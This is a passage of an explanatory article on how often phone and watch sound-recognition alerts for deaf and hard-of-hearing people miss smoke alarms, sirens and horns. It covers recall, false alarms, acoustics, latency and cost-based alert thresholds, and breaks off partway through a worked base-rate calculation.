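# Sound-recognition alerts for deaf people: how often they miss alarms, sirens and horns, and what this shows about testing safety-critical AI

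## Alerting devices for deaf people and the errors they make

Sound-recognition alerts are notifications from a phone, watch or similar device whose software has recognised a nearby sound, such as a smoke alarm, siren or car horn. The device vibrates, flashes or displays text so that a person who cannot hear the sound still learns of it. Researchers usually call the people these alerts serve deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH), a term that covers everyone from those with mild hearing loss to the profoundly deaf. Hearing people wearing headphones use the alerts too, but for a DHH user the alert may be the only sign of a fire in the next room or an ambulance at the junction. The software is therefore safety-critical, meaning that its failure can injure or kill someone.

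### Two families of device

The older type of alerting device does not recognize sounds. A wire or radio transmitter links a smoke detector or doorbell to a receiver, which activates a strobe light, a belt pager or a shaker under the mattress. When smoke reaches the detector, the circuit that sets off its horn also sends a signal to the receiver. No software has to interpret the signal, because it comes from a known detector. The system can still fail if a battery runs flat, the radio link drops or the shaker does not wake the sleeper. Laboratories certify the fire equipment against standards. The main limit is that the system covers only the rooms where somebody has fitted it, and nobody can fit a transmitter to every ambulance and car in a city.

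Newer devices work from the sound itself. A microphone feeds a sound-event classifier, a program that takes a short stretch of audio and gives each sound on a list a score. If the score for "siren" passes a set threshold, the device alerts the user. The source of the sound doesn't have to be linked to the device, so the device can work with the alarm already on a hotel ceiling or report a horn in the street. But unlike linked devices, it has to identify the sound, and it can misidentify it.

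Some bedside units combine the two families. They use a microphone to detect the beep pattern of an ordinary smoke alarm, as the second family does, and then set off a strobe or shaker, as the first does.

### From household sounds to sirens and horns

Sound recognition of this kind reached ordinary phones in 2020. That June, Apple included a feature called Sound Recognition in the test version of iOS 14, its phone software. MacRumors' *iOS 14 Can Notify Users About Sounds Like Fire Alarms and Doorbells* listed twelve sounds, including smoke detectors, sirens and car horns as well as cats and running water. Google followed in October with Sound Notifications for Android phones. *Important household sounds become more accessible* (Savla and Yuan, 2020) described a feature that recognised ten noises without an internet connection and alerted the user by notification, camera flash or vibration.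 The phone could also send the alert to a smartwatch, which mattered to people who worried about missing sounds in their sleep.

Google's feature is still mainly for use at home. Its help page, *Sound Notifications*, advises users to put the phone in the middle of the room, keep it clear of pillows and books, and turn the television down. The sounds it offers include smoke alarms and sirens but not car horns. *How to receive alerts when important sounds are detected around you*, a guide from the British accessible-computing charity AbilityNet, gives the default list for Android 16. Its emergency group covers smoke and fire alarms, shouting and sirens, but again no horns. Someone who relies on that list in traffic will not be alerted to horns, however accurate the classifier is.

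Apple's list of recognised sounds included horns from the start. Apple (2024) announced that deaf drivers and passengers could turn on alerts for horns and sirens in CarPlay, the system that shows iPhone functions on a car's screen. The alerts still rely on the phone's microphone; Apple's *Hearing* explains that the iPhone detects the siren or horn and the notification appears on the dashboard. 9to5Mac's *CarPlay in iOS 19* reported that an alert for a crying baby would be added in 2025. Users can also teach the phone to recognise an alarm or doorbell that it misses. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* instructs them to hold the phone near the sound, keep background noise to a minimum and let it listen.

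Apple (2026) announced in September that Sound Recognition would come to the Apple Watch Series 12 and would alert DHH users even when they had left their phone behind. The Apple Watch Ultra 4 also has the feature, and on both models recognition runs on the user's own devices, without sending audio to a server. The watch vibrates and shows a pop-up, according to Hawkins's *Apple Watch Audio Intelligence* (2026). Anyone who already used the feature on an iPhone gets it on the watch automatically, while others have to switch it on. By November, MacRumors' *Make Apple Watch Listen for Sounds Like the Doorbell* (2026) was presenting it as useful to hearing people as well. Pixel Magazine's *Como pôr o Apple Watch a ouvir a campainha e outros sons* (2026), a Portuguese guide, lists all fifteen of the current built-in sounds. Breaking glass, a kettle and coughing were not on the 2020 list.

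Smaller makers are also developing alerting devices. In September 2026, the design student Gargi Agrawalla won the UK James Dyson Award for an AI-based device that notifies deaf people of knocks and fire alarms (Hahn, 2026, *AI-powered alarm for deaf people wins UK James Dyson Award*).

### What the makers warn

Apple mentions sirens and alarms when promoting Sound Recognition, but tells users not to depend on it for them. A footnote in its current guide to features for older adults reads "Don't rely on Sound Recognition in circumstances where you may be harmed or injured", and also rules out high-risk situations, emergencies and navigation. The wording has hardly changed in six years. MacRumors reported the same exclusions for the 2020 test version, and Apple repeated them in its iOS 17 guide.

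Apple's support page for the new watch features, however, does not include this warning for Sound Recognition, although it does caution that the watch's summaries of conversations may be incomplete or inaccurate. Google's help page has no safety warning either. Pixel Magazine, which does not sell the watch, tells readers that the watch is no substitute for proper safety systems.

Apple's warning is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it excludes nearly every situation where a smoke alarm or a horn matters, including driving, where CarPlay can report a siren. A reader could also take it as routine legal caution and keep relying on the feature. Neither reading helps much with a decision, because the warning includes no failure rate. Apple could use the same wording for a system that fails once in ten thousand alarms or once in five.

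### What DHH people want to know about, and what they miss

The paper on SoundWatch, an experimental smartwatch app, cites a 2019 survey of 201 deaf and hard-of-hearing people by Leah Findlater and colleagues. Most respondents were highly interested in being aware of sounds, though their level of interest depended partly on whether they mainly signed, spoke or did both. They ranked urgent sounds, such as alarms and sirens, highly, and almost all wanted alerts they could both see and feel.

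More recent figures come from *UbiHearo* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an experimental phone assistant designed to explain sounds as well as name them. Before building it, the researchers surveyed 100 DHH people aged 15 to 60. Most reported missing sounds more than once a day: 71% at home, 65% at school or work, 68% on the move and 71% outdoors. They said this happened because sounds were short, overlapped with others or were covered by noise and speech. Outdoors, 73% gave priority to safety-related sounds such as traffic, while 61% gave priority to speech and other social cues when indoors.

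These percentages count people, so they don't measure the share of sounds missed or how well any app works. They also rely on memory, and people can only report missed sounds they found out about later, from a neighbour or from the consequences, so the true frequency could well be higher.

The respondents wanted more than a name for the sound. Of the 100, 85 expected some guidance with the alert, and 67 of those 85 found a label alone too little to judge how urgent the sound was. For car horns, 78% said that giving the same advice in every setting would be useless or misleading. This result is weaker than it looks because the fixed advice Wu and colleagues offered was to ignore the horn, which is poor advice for anyone on a road. When moving outdoors, 63% preferred a faster response, while 72% preferred higher accuracy when sitting indoors. A horn alert that arrives after the car has passed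 is of little use, but it will still count as a success in a test unless the tester has set a time limit.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester plays 1,000 recordings to a phone that can report two target sounds, smoke alarms and sirens. The invented counts below show how the phone responded.

| Sound played | Alert: "smoke alarm" | Alert: "siren" | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm | 90 | 4 | 6 | 100 |
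| Siren | 5 | 80 | 15 | 100 |
| Other sounds | 25 | 15 | 760 | 800 |

The phone correctly identified 90 of the 100 smoke alarms, so its recall for that sound, the share of real target sounds that the system detects, is 90%. The other ten are misses, or false negatives, meaning that the alarm sounded but the phone gave no smoke-alarm alert. The miss rate is the share of real target sounds that the system misses, so it always equals 1 minus recall, which is 10% here. For sirens, the recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%.

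Of the ten missed smoke alarms, six produced no alert and four produced a wrong-label alert, which notifies the user but names a different sound, in this case "siren". Ordinary scoring counts all ten the same way, but a wrong-label alert can affect the user differently from no alert. A wrist vibration at three in the morning may get someone out of bed whatever the screen shows, but the wrong label may also send them to the window to look for an ambulance while there is a fire in their home.

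False alarms, or false positives, are alerts for a target sound that did not occur. Of the phone's 120 smoke-alarm alerts, 30 were false, with 5 caused by sirens and 25 by other sounds. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a real target sound, so here it is 90 out of 120, or 75%. In *This hidden iPhone feature turns your device into a baby monitor*, a reviewer for the consumer technology site Tom's Guide says his iPhone kept falsely reporting doorbells when he was out, and even in a fairly quiet office. He advises switching off individual sounds when they aren't needed. That is sensible for doorbells, but someone who switches off siren alerts and forgets to switch them on again will not be alerted to any sirens.

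All these rates depend on what the tester counts as one occurrence. A smoke alarm may sound for many minutes, giving the classifier hundreds of chances to detect it, while a driver may press the horn once for half a second. If the tester scores each short clip separately, a recall of 50% could mean that the phone eventually reports nearly every smoke alarm but misses half of all horns.

### How a system can be 99% accurate and miss every alarm

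Makers and researchers often summarise a test by its accuracy, the share of all recordings that the system handled correctly. The phone in the table handled 90 + 80 + 760 of the 1,000 recordings correctly, an accuracy of 93%. The figure is this high even though the phone misses one siren in five, because 760 of the 930 correct results were cases where it stayed silent when there was nothing to report.

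A small change in the mix of test sounds can make accuracy worthless as a measure. If a tester plays 10 recordings of smoke alarms and 990 of other sounds to a phone that never gives an alert, the phone is right 990 times out of 1,000. Its accuracy is 99%, but its recall is zero and its miss rate is 100%. The base rate of alarms, meaning how often they occur in ordinary use, is even lower than in this test. If a smoke alarm sounds for two minutes in a year, a phone with a broken microphone is right for all but two of the year's 525,600 minutes, an accuracy above 99.999%.

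A system can have a high average score and still fail on an important sound, even when the test contains plenty of target sounds. On a test with equal numbers of recordings for each of Apple's fifteen sounds, a system that recognised fourteen of them perfectly and the car horn never would score 93%. In practice, the failures are likely to be less clear-cut and concentrated in the difficult cases. Wu and colleagues argue that many systems with high average accuracy still miss the events DHH users care about most, those that are brief, overlap with other sounds or have a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), meaning that the sound is hardly stronger at the microphone than the background. They give this as their reason for building their own system, so it should be checked against measurements, though it fits what their respondents said about the sounds they miss themselves.

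Recall for one named sound avoids both of these problems, but it describes performance only on the test recordings. Performance in use may differ because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. For example, a classifier that learned car horns from clean recordings may have to recognise one from inside a coat pocket on a wet street, with a bus in the way.

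At home, a user can bring conditions closer to those of a test by following Google's advice to clear a space for the phone and turn the television down. But an iPhone that she trained on her alarm from close by, in a quiet moment, may still have to detect it one night from two rooms away through a closed door. On the pavement, she has almost no control over the traffic noise or her distance from a horn. Even if the maker of her app publishes an accuracy of 95%, she may still not know how often it will miss a horn that sounds near her.

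## How a phone or watch hears an alarm and names it

A device alerts its user to a sound only if enough of the sound reaches the microphone while the device is recording and the software then gives the right label a high enough score. Smoke alarms, sirens and horns differ so much in length, pitch and loudness that a device can recognize one reliably and another poorly.

### Smoke alarms, sirens and horns

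Smoke alarms follow a fixed rhythm. The standard *Acoustics — Audible emergency evacuation signal* (ISO 8201, 1987) specifies three half-second pulses with half-second gaps between them, then a pause of 1.5 seconds. This four-second cycle must repeat for at least three minutes. The signal must reach at least 65 decibels (dB) everywhere people are meant to hear it.

The standard leaves the pitch open because, according to its introduction, background noise varies so much between buildings that no single sound could be heard in all of them. Each building can use whichever sound carries best there, such as a bell, a steady tone or a sweeping tone, as long as it keeps the rhythm. The current edition, ISO's *Alarm systems — Audible emergency evacuation signal — Requirements* (2017), still identifies the signal by its rhythm, but changes the pattern so that voice-alarm systems can use it.

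Home smoke alarms sound more alike than the standard requires, because most contain the same type of small, efficient horn. Their usual pitch is near 3,100 hertz (Hz). *The Audibility of Smoke Alarms in Residential Homes* (Lee, 2005), a study for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, reports a typical range of 3,000 to 4,000 Hz and a measured pitch of 3,200 Hz for the alarm used in its tests. Some alarms use a much lower tone of about 520 Hz, which wakes more sleepers. A classifier trained only on high-pitched alarms may miss the low-pitched ones, even though they follow the standard rhythm.

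ISO 8201 does not cover emergency vehicle sirens, which vary far more. Damiano, Dietzen and van Waterschoot (2024), in *Frequency Tracking Features for Data-Efficient Deep Siren Identification*, sort them into three types. A two-tone siren alternates between two pitches, a wail rises and falls slowly, and a yelp does the same quickly. In all three, the pitch changes in a repeating cycle, which distinguishes sirens from traffic noise. But sirens differ strongly between countries, and even two of the same type can sound quite different. A classifier trained on American wails may miss a European two-tone siren.

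A car horn has no such cycle and produces a steady note or chord for as long as the driver presses it, which may be a fraction of a second. How often people hear one depends on where they live. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024), a review of how drivers signal to each other, describes honking as frequent in China, India and Thailand but uncommon in North America and most of Europe, where the law may restrict it to warnings. An app that reports every horn could therefore be useful in Oslo but send an unbearable number of alerts in Delhi, even with the same classifier.

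### What reaches the microphone

Decibels are a logarithmic scale, on which 10 dB more means ten times the sound energy. In the open, a sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance from its source doubles, because the same energy spreads over four times the area. If a horn has level L₀ at distance r₀, its level at distance r is

L(r) = L₀ − 20 log₁₀(r / r₀).

Suppose a horn measures 100 dB at 4 metres, and a deaf pedestrian is standing 32 metres away beside a road with traffic noise of 75 dB. (These levels are assumed to keep the sums simple.) The horn's level drops by 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so after three doublings it is 100 − 18 = 82 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio is 82 − 75 = 7 dB. If a passing bus raises the noise to 85 dB, the ratio falls to −3 dB, and the horn is quieter than the background. Wu and colleagues tested the sound detector in their phone assistant, UbiHearo,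 at ratios of 15, 20 and 25 dB. Even without the bus, this horn would have to be within about 13 metres of the pedestrian for the ratio to reach 15 dB.

If a coat pocket or sleeve takes 10 dB off every sound from outside, it weakens the horn and the traffic equally, and the ratio stays at 7 dB. The ratio falls when the cloth rubs against the microphone and makes noise of its own. If that adds 70 dB of rustling to traffic now at 65 dB, the total noise is about 71 dB. The horn is now at 72 dB, so the ratio drops to less than 1 dB. Real cloth also muffles high pitches more than low ones, so a pocket can change the character of a sound as well as its strength.

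Indoors, a wall weakens the alarm but not a television on the listener's side, so the ratio of alarm to background noise falls by the full loss. A US product standard requires a smoke alarm to produce at least 85 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing) at 10 feet. Lee measured the indoor losses in three American homes. Closing a lightweight door reduced the alarm's level by 10 to 20 dBA, and each storey reduced it by about 20 dBA. In a house built in 1960, an alarm at the foot of the basement stairs measured 97 dBA directly underneath, 52 dBA in the main bedroom with the door open and 45 dBA with it shut. In a larger house, a basement alarm measured only about 30 dBA in a closed bedroom on the second floor.

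These levels matter because some apps discard quiet sounds. The smartwatch app in *SoundWatch* (Jain, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) ignores anything below 45 dB. With that cutoff, the 45 dBA alarm is borderline, and the 30 dBA alarm would never produce an alert, however good the classifier. Linked smoke alarms largely solve this problem, because the one nearest the bedroom sounds too.

Bedroom noise makes an alarm harder to detect, though perhaps less than you would expect from the overall signal-to-noise ratio. Lee notes that a room air conditioner can produce 55 dBA, which gives a 45 dBA alarm a ratio of −10 dB. But nearly all the alarm's energy is in a narrow range around 3,200 Hz, while fan noise covers many frequencies. A classifier that examines each frequency range separately may still detect the alarm.

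### Whether the device is listening

Constant listening can use a lot of power. When Wu and colleagues ran YAMNet, a Google sound-event classifier, continuously on a Pixel 8 phone, they measured a power draw of 7,836 milliwatts, enough to empty the battery in a little over two hours. Their own detector used 20 milliwatts, but it does not listen all the time and does a much simpler job. It separates speech from other sounds by the energy in seven frequency bands.

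UbiHearo turns on the microphone at 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 seconds of every ten-second cycle. Each listening window lasts between 0.02 and 1.60 seconds, and the maximum drops to 1.00 second once the battery is down to 50%. If the detector finds only silence or irrelevant noise, the system sleeps until the next window. Otherwise, it records for longer.

A horn blast can start and end between listening windows, while the system is inactive. Windows open every 2.5 seconds, and a 0.3-second blast overlaps one if it starts while the window is open or less than 0.3 seconds before it opens. If the blast starts at a random moment, the chance of an overlap is (window length + 0.3) / 2.5, with the length in seconds. The chance that the whole blast falls inside a window is (window length − 0.3) / 2.5, or zero if the window is shorter than the blast.

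| Listening window | Some of the horn falls inside | All of the horn falls inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 13% | 0% |
| 1.00 s | 52% | 28% |
| 1.60 s | 76% | 52% |

This is an illustration based on the published schedule, not a result from the paper. It fits a quiet street best, because on a noisy road, traffic may already have switched the system to its longer recording when the horn sounds, which would improve the odds of catching it. But a recording that overlaps the horn by only a few hundredths of a second gives the software very little sound to analyze.

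The same schedule is almost harmless for a smoke alarm. Because the alarm's cycle takes 4 seconds and the windows come every 2.5 seconds, successive windows fall at different points in the cycle. With exact timing, even a 0.02-second window will coincide with a pulse within nine seconds, and about 27 of the 72 windows in three minutes will do so. But a system that listened briefly once every four seconds would listen at the same point in each cycle and could repeatedly land in a gap.

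Wu and colleagues measured how recall changes with the schedule by playing streams of ten-second clips separated by silence. Recall was 80.5% with two windows per ten seconds, 86.2% with three, 95.7% with four and 97.1% with five. They chose four. On that schedule, any sound longer than 2.5 seconds overlaps at least one window, but a short horn blast can fall between windows. The streams mixed speech, alarms and short sounds, so the 95.7% is a poor guide to recall for horns.

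SoundWatch avoids the gaps by recording continuously, which drains the battery faster. The watch's battery took 15.2 hours to fall to 30% when the watch sent its recordings to a phone for classification, and 3.3 hours when the watch classified them itself.

### From sound to picture to score

SoundWatch measures the air pressure at the microphone 16,000 times a second, which is enough to capture pitches up to 8,000 Hz. It splits these measurements into one-second buffers. Before classifying a buffer, the software usually converts it into a log-mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one side and pitch along the other.

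Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoSound*, describe a typical recipe. The software takes a slice of 25 milliseconds, calculates how much energy it contains at each frequency, moves on by 10 milliseconds and repeats. It then groups the frequencies into 64 bands spaced along the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by separating low pitches more finely than high ones. The usual conversion from a frequency f is

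m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f / 700),

which puts the bands about 40 Hz apart near 400 Hz and about 150 Hz apart near 3,200 Hz. Finally, it takes the logarithm of each band's energy, so that a faint sound is still visible beside a loud one. One second of audio becomes a grid of 100 by 64 numbers. In such a picture, a smoke alarm is a broken horizontal stripe, a siren is a curve that climbs and falls, and a horn is a short stack of parallel lines.

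The standard identifies a smoke alarm by a four-second rhythm, but a one-second buffer holds only about one pulse's worth of tone, so it cannot show the group of three. An oven timer with a similar pitch may look much the same. A randomly placed buffer has a one-in-eight chance of falling entirely within the 1.5-second pause and containing no alarm. This hardly matters if the software examines every buffer, since the next one will contain a pulse. A single horn blast does not repeat, and if the buffers do not overlap, a 0.3-second blast has a 30% chance of being split between two of them.

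A convolutional neural network then processes the grid much as it would a photograph. It slides small filters across the grid and records how well each one matches at each point. The first layers of filters respond to simple shapes, such as an edge or a short rising line. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, and the last layer converts the patterns into a score for each sound on the list. A program sets the filters during training, adjusting them until the scores agree with the labels on thousands of example recordings. YAMNet is a pre-trained network of this kind that developers can use.

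The resemblance to photographs is close enough for developers to reuse networks built for images, a method called transfer learning. A network that can already pick out shapes needs fewer new examples than one that starts from nothing. For SoundWatch, Jain and colleagues retrained four image-recognition networks on 35.6 hours of recordings of 20 sounds, taken from six online sound libraries. Such libraries offer high-quality recordings with reliable labels, which are good for training but don't sound much like what a watch picks up at a bus stop. When one participant tried the watch outdoors, it identified cars as running water.

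SoundWatch alerts the user when the top score is at least 50% and the sound is loud enough. Raising that threshold would reduce false alarms but cause more misses. Overlapping sounds can also cause misses in a network whose scores must add up to 100%. If a siren and a horn sound together and each scores 45%, neither reaches the threshold, and the user gets no alert although the network has detected both.

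Training a network on more recordings from one collection does not always make it much better at recognizing sirens in another, as Damiano and colleagues found. They trained a spectrogram network on one collection and tested it on unused recordings from that collection and on a second, unrelated one. They scored it by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. With only nine training examples, the network scored 0.87 on the first collection and 0.78 on the second. With the full training set of more than 800, it scored 0.98 on the first but only 0.79 on the second.

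To fix this, they replaced the picture with two measurements: the pitch of the strongest tone, which a self-adjusting filter follows from moment to moment, and that tone's share of the total sound energy. A siren produces a smooth, repeating pitch curve and a high share, while traffic produces neither. A network trained on these measurements matched the picture-based network on the first collection and scored 0.86 on the second, with a seventh of the parameters. That is a real improvement, but the network still does much worse on unfamiliar recordings than on familiar ones. Because the method needs a tone to follow, it is suited to detecting sirens but can't replace a general classifier.

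### How late the alert arrives

Jain and colleagues measured SoundWatch's delay from the start of the one-second recording to the notification on the watch. When the watch recorded the sound and a phone classified it, the delay averaged 2.2 seconds. Recording took one second, running the network took about 0.6 seconds, and preparing the spectrogram, sending data over the wireless link and displaying the alert took the rest. Having the phone forward the work over the internet to a more powerful computer cut the total to 1.8 seconds, while the watch alone needed 5.9 seconds. Newer watches are faster than the 2020 hardware tested, but a system that waits for a full second of sound cannot get below one second by this measure.

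How long a user waits also depends on when the sound starts. If a horn starts halfway through a buffer, the alert follows about 1.7 seconds later. If it starts so late that only the next buffer holds enough of it to recognize, the delay is back above two seconds.

A two-second delay makes little difference for a smoke alarm, but it matters for a car horn. In 2.2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 31 metres and a pedestrian walks about 3 metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane. If a driver 30 metres away sounds the horn at someone stepping into the road, the watch will vibrate at about the moment the car arrives. The alert can still help when a driver honks repeatedly or is waiting behind someone, but it is too slow to warn of an imminent collision.

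Of the eight DHH people who tried SoundWatch, five named five seconds as the longest delay they would generally accept, but for urgent sounds such as horns and fire alarms the participants wanted the shortest delay possible, even if that meant more mistakes. Fanzeres, Vivacqua and Biscainho (2018), in *Mobile Sound Recognition for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing*, also set five seconds as the upper limit for their phone app. They took it from research on how long people will wait for a mobile device to respond, which has little bearing on traffic, where the same car covers almost 70 metres in five seconds.

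Speed also affects the choice of network. Of the four that Jain and colleagues tested, the most accurate took 610 milliseconds to classify a sound on the phone. The fastest took 52 milliseconds but was by far the least accurate.

### Sounds that users record themselves

*ProtoSound* describes how an app can learn a user's own doorbell or alarm from very few examples. In the test version, the user makes five one-second recordings of a sound. A trained network converts each recording into a list of numbers, with similar sounds producing similar lists, and the app averages the five lists into a "prototype" for that sound. To identify a new sound, the app converts it in the same way and finds the nearest prototype.

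The nearest prototype may still be a poor match, as when a lorry passes and the app has prototypes only for a kettle, a doorbell and a dog. The app therefore divides the distance to the nearest prototype by the distance to the second nearest. If the result is 0.6 or less, it reports the sound that the nearest prototype represents, and otherwise it treats the sound as unknown. For example, distances of 2 and 5 give 0.4, which triggers an alert, but distances of 4 and 5 give 0.8, which does not.

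This rule prevents many false alarms, but it can cause misses that a user would not expect. Suppose she has recorded her smoke alarm and later adds a carbon monoxide alarm that sounds much like it. When the smoke alarm goes off, the sound is close to both prototypes, so the ratio approaches 1 and the app may report nothing. The app would have recognised the smoke alarm before she added the second one.

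To cope with the background noise in a new place, ProtoSound adjusts the recordings by calculating

new sample = 0.7 × recording + 0.3 × (background in the new place − background in the old place).

The developers chose the weight of 0.3 by trial and error on two public collections of sounds. The adjustment needs only a short recording of the new background, so the user does not have to record each sound again there.

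It is hard to record a passing ambulance five times, and few people want to set off a fire alarm for practice. ProtoSound supplies ready-made samples of ten such sounds from an online library. These samples lose some of the benefit of personal recordings, because a sample alarm may have a different pitch from the user's own.

Recording mistakes are harder to deal with. When the developers tested the method on sounds that DHH people had collected around their homes, they found clips that did not seem to contain the labelled sound, including one participant's recordings of an egg cooker. A hearing person would notice the mistake on playback, but a profoundly deaf user may have no way of knowing that she has trained the app on background noise.

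### Fixed rules and language models

After UbiHearo detects a sound, a small language model uses the phone's movement, Wi-Fi and satellite reception to estimate whether the user is indoors or outdoors, and still or moving. A second model, which accepts audio as well as text, uses that estimate and the recording to write brief advice. Wu and colleagues trained the second model on pairs of good and bad answers. For a distant horn heard by someone sitting indoors, the good answer is that no action is needed. For a nearby horn heard by someone walking outside, the good answer is to slow down and check for vehicles.

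Language models are slow and can make things up, so UbiHearo first checks for sirens and alarms with two fixed rules. A sound counts as a siren if at least 35% of its energy is between 400 and 2,000 Hz and it oscillates over time. It counts as an alarm if at least 30% of its energy is between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz and its peaks repeat. A sound that meets either rule triggers an alert without going through a language model.

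The advantage of such rules is that anyone can work out where they fail. A typical smoke alarm that is as loud as the background noise supplies half the total energy and easily passes the 30% test. In the bedroom with the air conditioner, where the alarm is 10 dB weaker than the noise, it supplies only one eleventh of the energy, about 9%. Unless the air conditioner adds enough energy in the same range, the alarm fails the test and has to go through the slower language model. A 520 Hz alarm with a square waveform has only about 5% of its energy between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, so it fails the alarm rule even in a silent room. It might pass as a siren if its pulses count as oscillation, which would at least give the user a warning.

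Horns have no rule of their own. Wu and colleagues include them among their examples of sounds that are not safety-critical, which go through the language model. This is defensible, since most horns are meant for somebody else and the right response depends on where the user is. But it means that the slowest method handles the sound that leaves the least time to react. For users moving outdoors, processing took an average of 1.2 seconds on a Pixel 8 and 0.9 seconds on a Pixel 9. For users sitting indoors, it took 3.3 and 2.2 seconds, because the model gives them longer answers. Any wait for the next listening window adds to these times.

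Larger audio-language models might understand the sounds better, but Wu and colleagues considered the ones they compared, which have seven or eight billion parameters, too demanding to run continuously on a phone. Their own two models have a combined 3.3 billion parameters and take up about 0.8 gigabytes after heavy compression.

Adding context also introduces a new kind of error. Under a railway bridge beside a row of shops, a phone may have poor satellite reception but plenty of Wi-Fi, so the system could wrongly infer that the user is indoors. If a horn sounds, the system could recognise it correctly but advise the user to ignore it, which is worse than giving no alert. In everyday trials, Wu and colleagues traced some errors to weak satellite and Wi-Fi signals. The system also misidentified sounds, mistaking the sound of a traffic light for an alert and confusing train whistles with wind.

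## Where to set the alert threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

SoundWatch applies the same two cutoffs, a score of 50% and a loudness of 45 dB, to all twenty of its sounds, although missing a chirping bird does no harm and missing a smoke alarm could be fatal. That difference is a reason to lower the threshold for smoke alarms. But fires are so rare that a low threshold can make the one real alert hard to notice among thousands of false ones.

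### Trading misses for false alarms

Suppose a classifier scores sound in one-second windows. The invented figures below show how it might perform on smoke alarms at four thresholds. The false-alarm rate is the share of alarm-free windows that trigger an alert.

| Threshold | Alarm windows detected | Alarm windows missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
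| 90% | 85% | 15% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 60% | 40% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of warning sounds detected against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the device along its curve, so lowering misses this way always raises false alarms. To reduce both, the maker needs a better classifier, a cleaner recording or more of the sound to analyze.

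Bilen, Ferroni and colleagues at Audio Analytic, a sound-recognition company, adapted these curves to sound recognition in *A Framework for the Robust Evaluation of Sound Event Detection* (2019). They objected that an F1 score describes a system at only one threshold. Their polyphonic sound detection score summarises the whole curve in one number. *Post-Processing Independent Evaluation of Sound Event Detection Systems* (2023) explains that the tester averages recall over all the sounds, subtracts a penalty if recall is much lower for some sounds than for others, and measures the area under the resulting curve up to a maximum false-alarm rate. The penalty limits how far good results on doorbells can offset poor results on car horns.

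Researchers still use the score. *Sleep Sound Event Detection Powered by Learnable Multi-Resolution Adaptive Line Enhancer* (2026), for instance, gives the maximum in false alarms per hour. That unit is a poor fit for bedside alerts. A user who will accept one false smoke alert a month will accept about one every 720 hours. If the tester sets the maximum at one per hour, 719/720 of the range that counts towards the score is above that user's limit. She needs to know the recall at her own limit, which the score doesn't show because it is an area under a curve.

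### The cost rule

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, so that one in five of the sounds it scores at 20% is an alarm. Let p be the probability that a given sound is an alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm.

An alert is a mistake if there is no alarm, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Silence is a mistake if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The device should alert when

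(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss.

Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), and therefore

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

With calibrated scores, a 50% threshold is right only if a missed smoke alarm is exactly as bad as a false one. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the device should alert its user even when the sound is almost certainly harmless.

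Elkan (2001) derived a more general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He points out that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy and so use a 50% threshold by default. To illustrate a better choice, he describes a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Getting out of bed is a nuisance whether or not there is a fire, so the cost of a miss should include only the harm that an alert would have prevented. If the watch takes 2.2 seconds to vibrate after a car horn sounds and the car arrives in two, the alert prevents nothing. C_miss is then zero, the threshold rises to 100%, and there is no reason to alert. C_miss is substantial if the car is still 100 metres away when the driver sounds the horn.

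The rule also needs scores that behave like probabilities, and many do not. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, warns developers that scores from its YAMNet classifier are not calibrated and that each sound will probably need its own threshold. An answer in the developers' forum thread *Yamnet class prediction score* explains that YAMNet scores each sound independently, so the range of scores may differ between sounds. For example, a siren might rarely score above 40% while speech often reaches 90%. When Huang, Chhabria and Jain (2023) put YAMNet into SoundWatch for the field trial in *Not There Yet*, the app still used a 50% threshold for every sound. Without calibrated scores, nobody can tell what ratio of costs that threshold implies, and the ratio may differ from sound to sound.

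SoundWatch's 45 dB setting does not fit the rule. It blocks the alert for a faint smoke alarm even if the classifier assigns the alarm a 99% probability, which would make sense only if a false alarm were at least 99 times as bad as a miss. A minimum loudness is reasonable for speech or running water, where a faint sound probably concerns somebody else, but a faint smoke alarm may be coming from the user's basement.

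### Eighty-six thousand chances a day to be wrong

A device that classifies every second of sound makes 24 × 60 × 60 = 86,400 decisions a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it gives about 86 false alerts a day. A household might have a real fire alarm once in five years, and in that time the device would give about 158,000 false alerts. False alerts tend to come in clusters, as when a kettle whistles for twenty seconds, so a device that groups them will send fewer, but even if grouping cut the number by 90%, more than eight a day would remain.

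To give one false alert a month, the device needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 2.6 million windows. Even the strictest setting in the table produces two or three false alerts a month, and it misses 40% of the seconds in which an alarm is sounding.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) found the same difficulty in cars, where imminent collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the sensor is very good.

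At first sight this contradicts the cost rule, which called for a threshold of 0.1%. The two fit together once the score takes account of the base rate. Developers often train a classifier on far more alarms than anyone meets in daily life, and its scores are then too high for ordinary use. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of windows with and without alarms, and it scores a sound at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. In the user's home, an alarm sounds for two minutes a year, so the odds against a random second containing one are about 263,000 to 1. Multiplying the two gives

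99 × (1 / 263,000) ≈ 0.0004.

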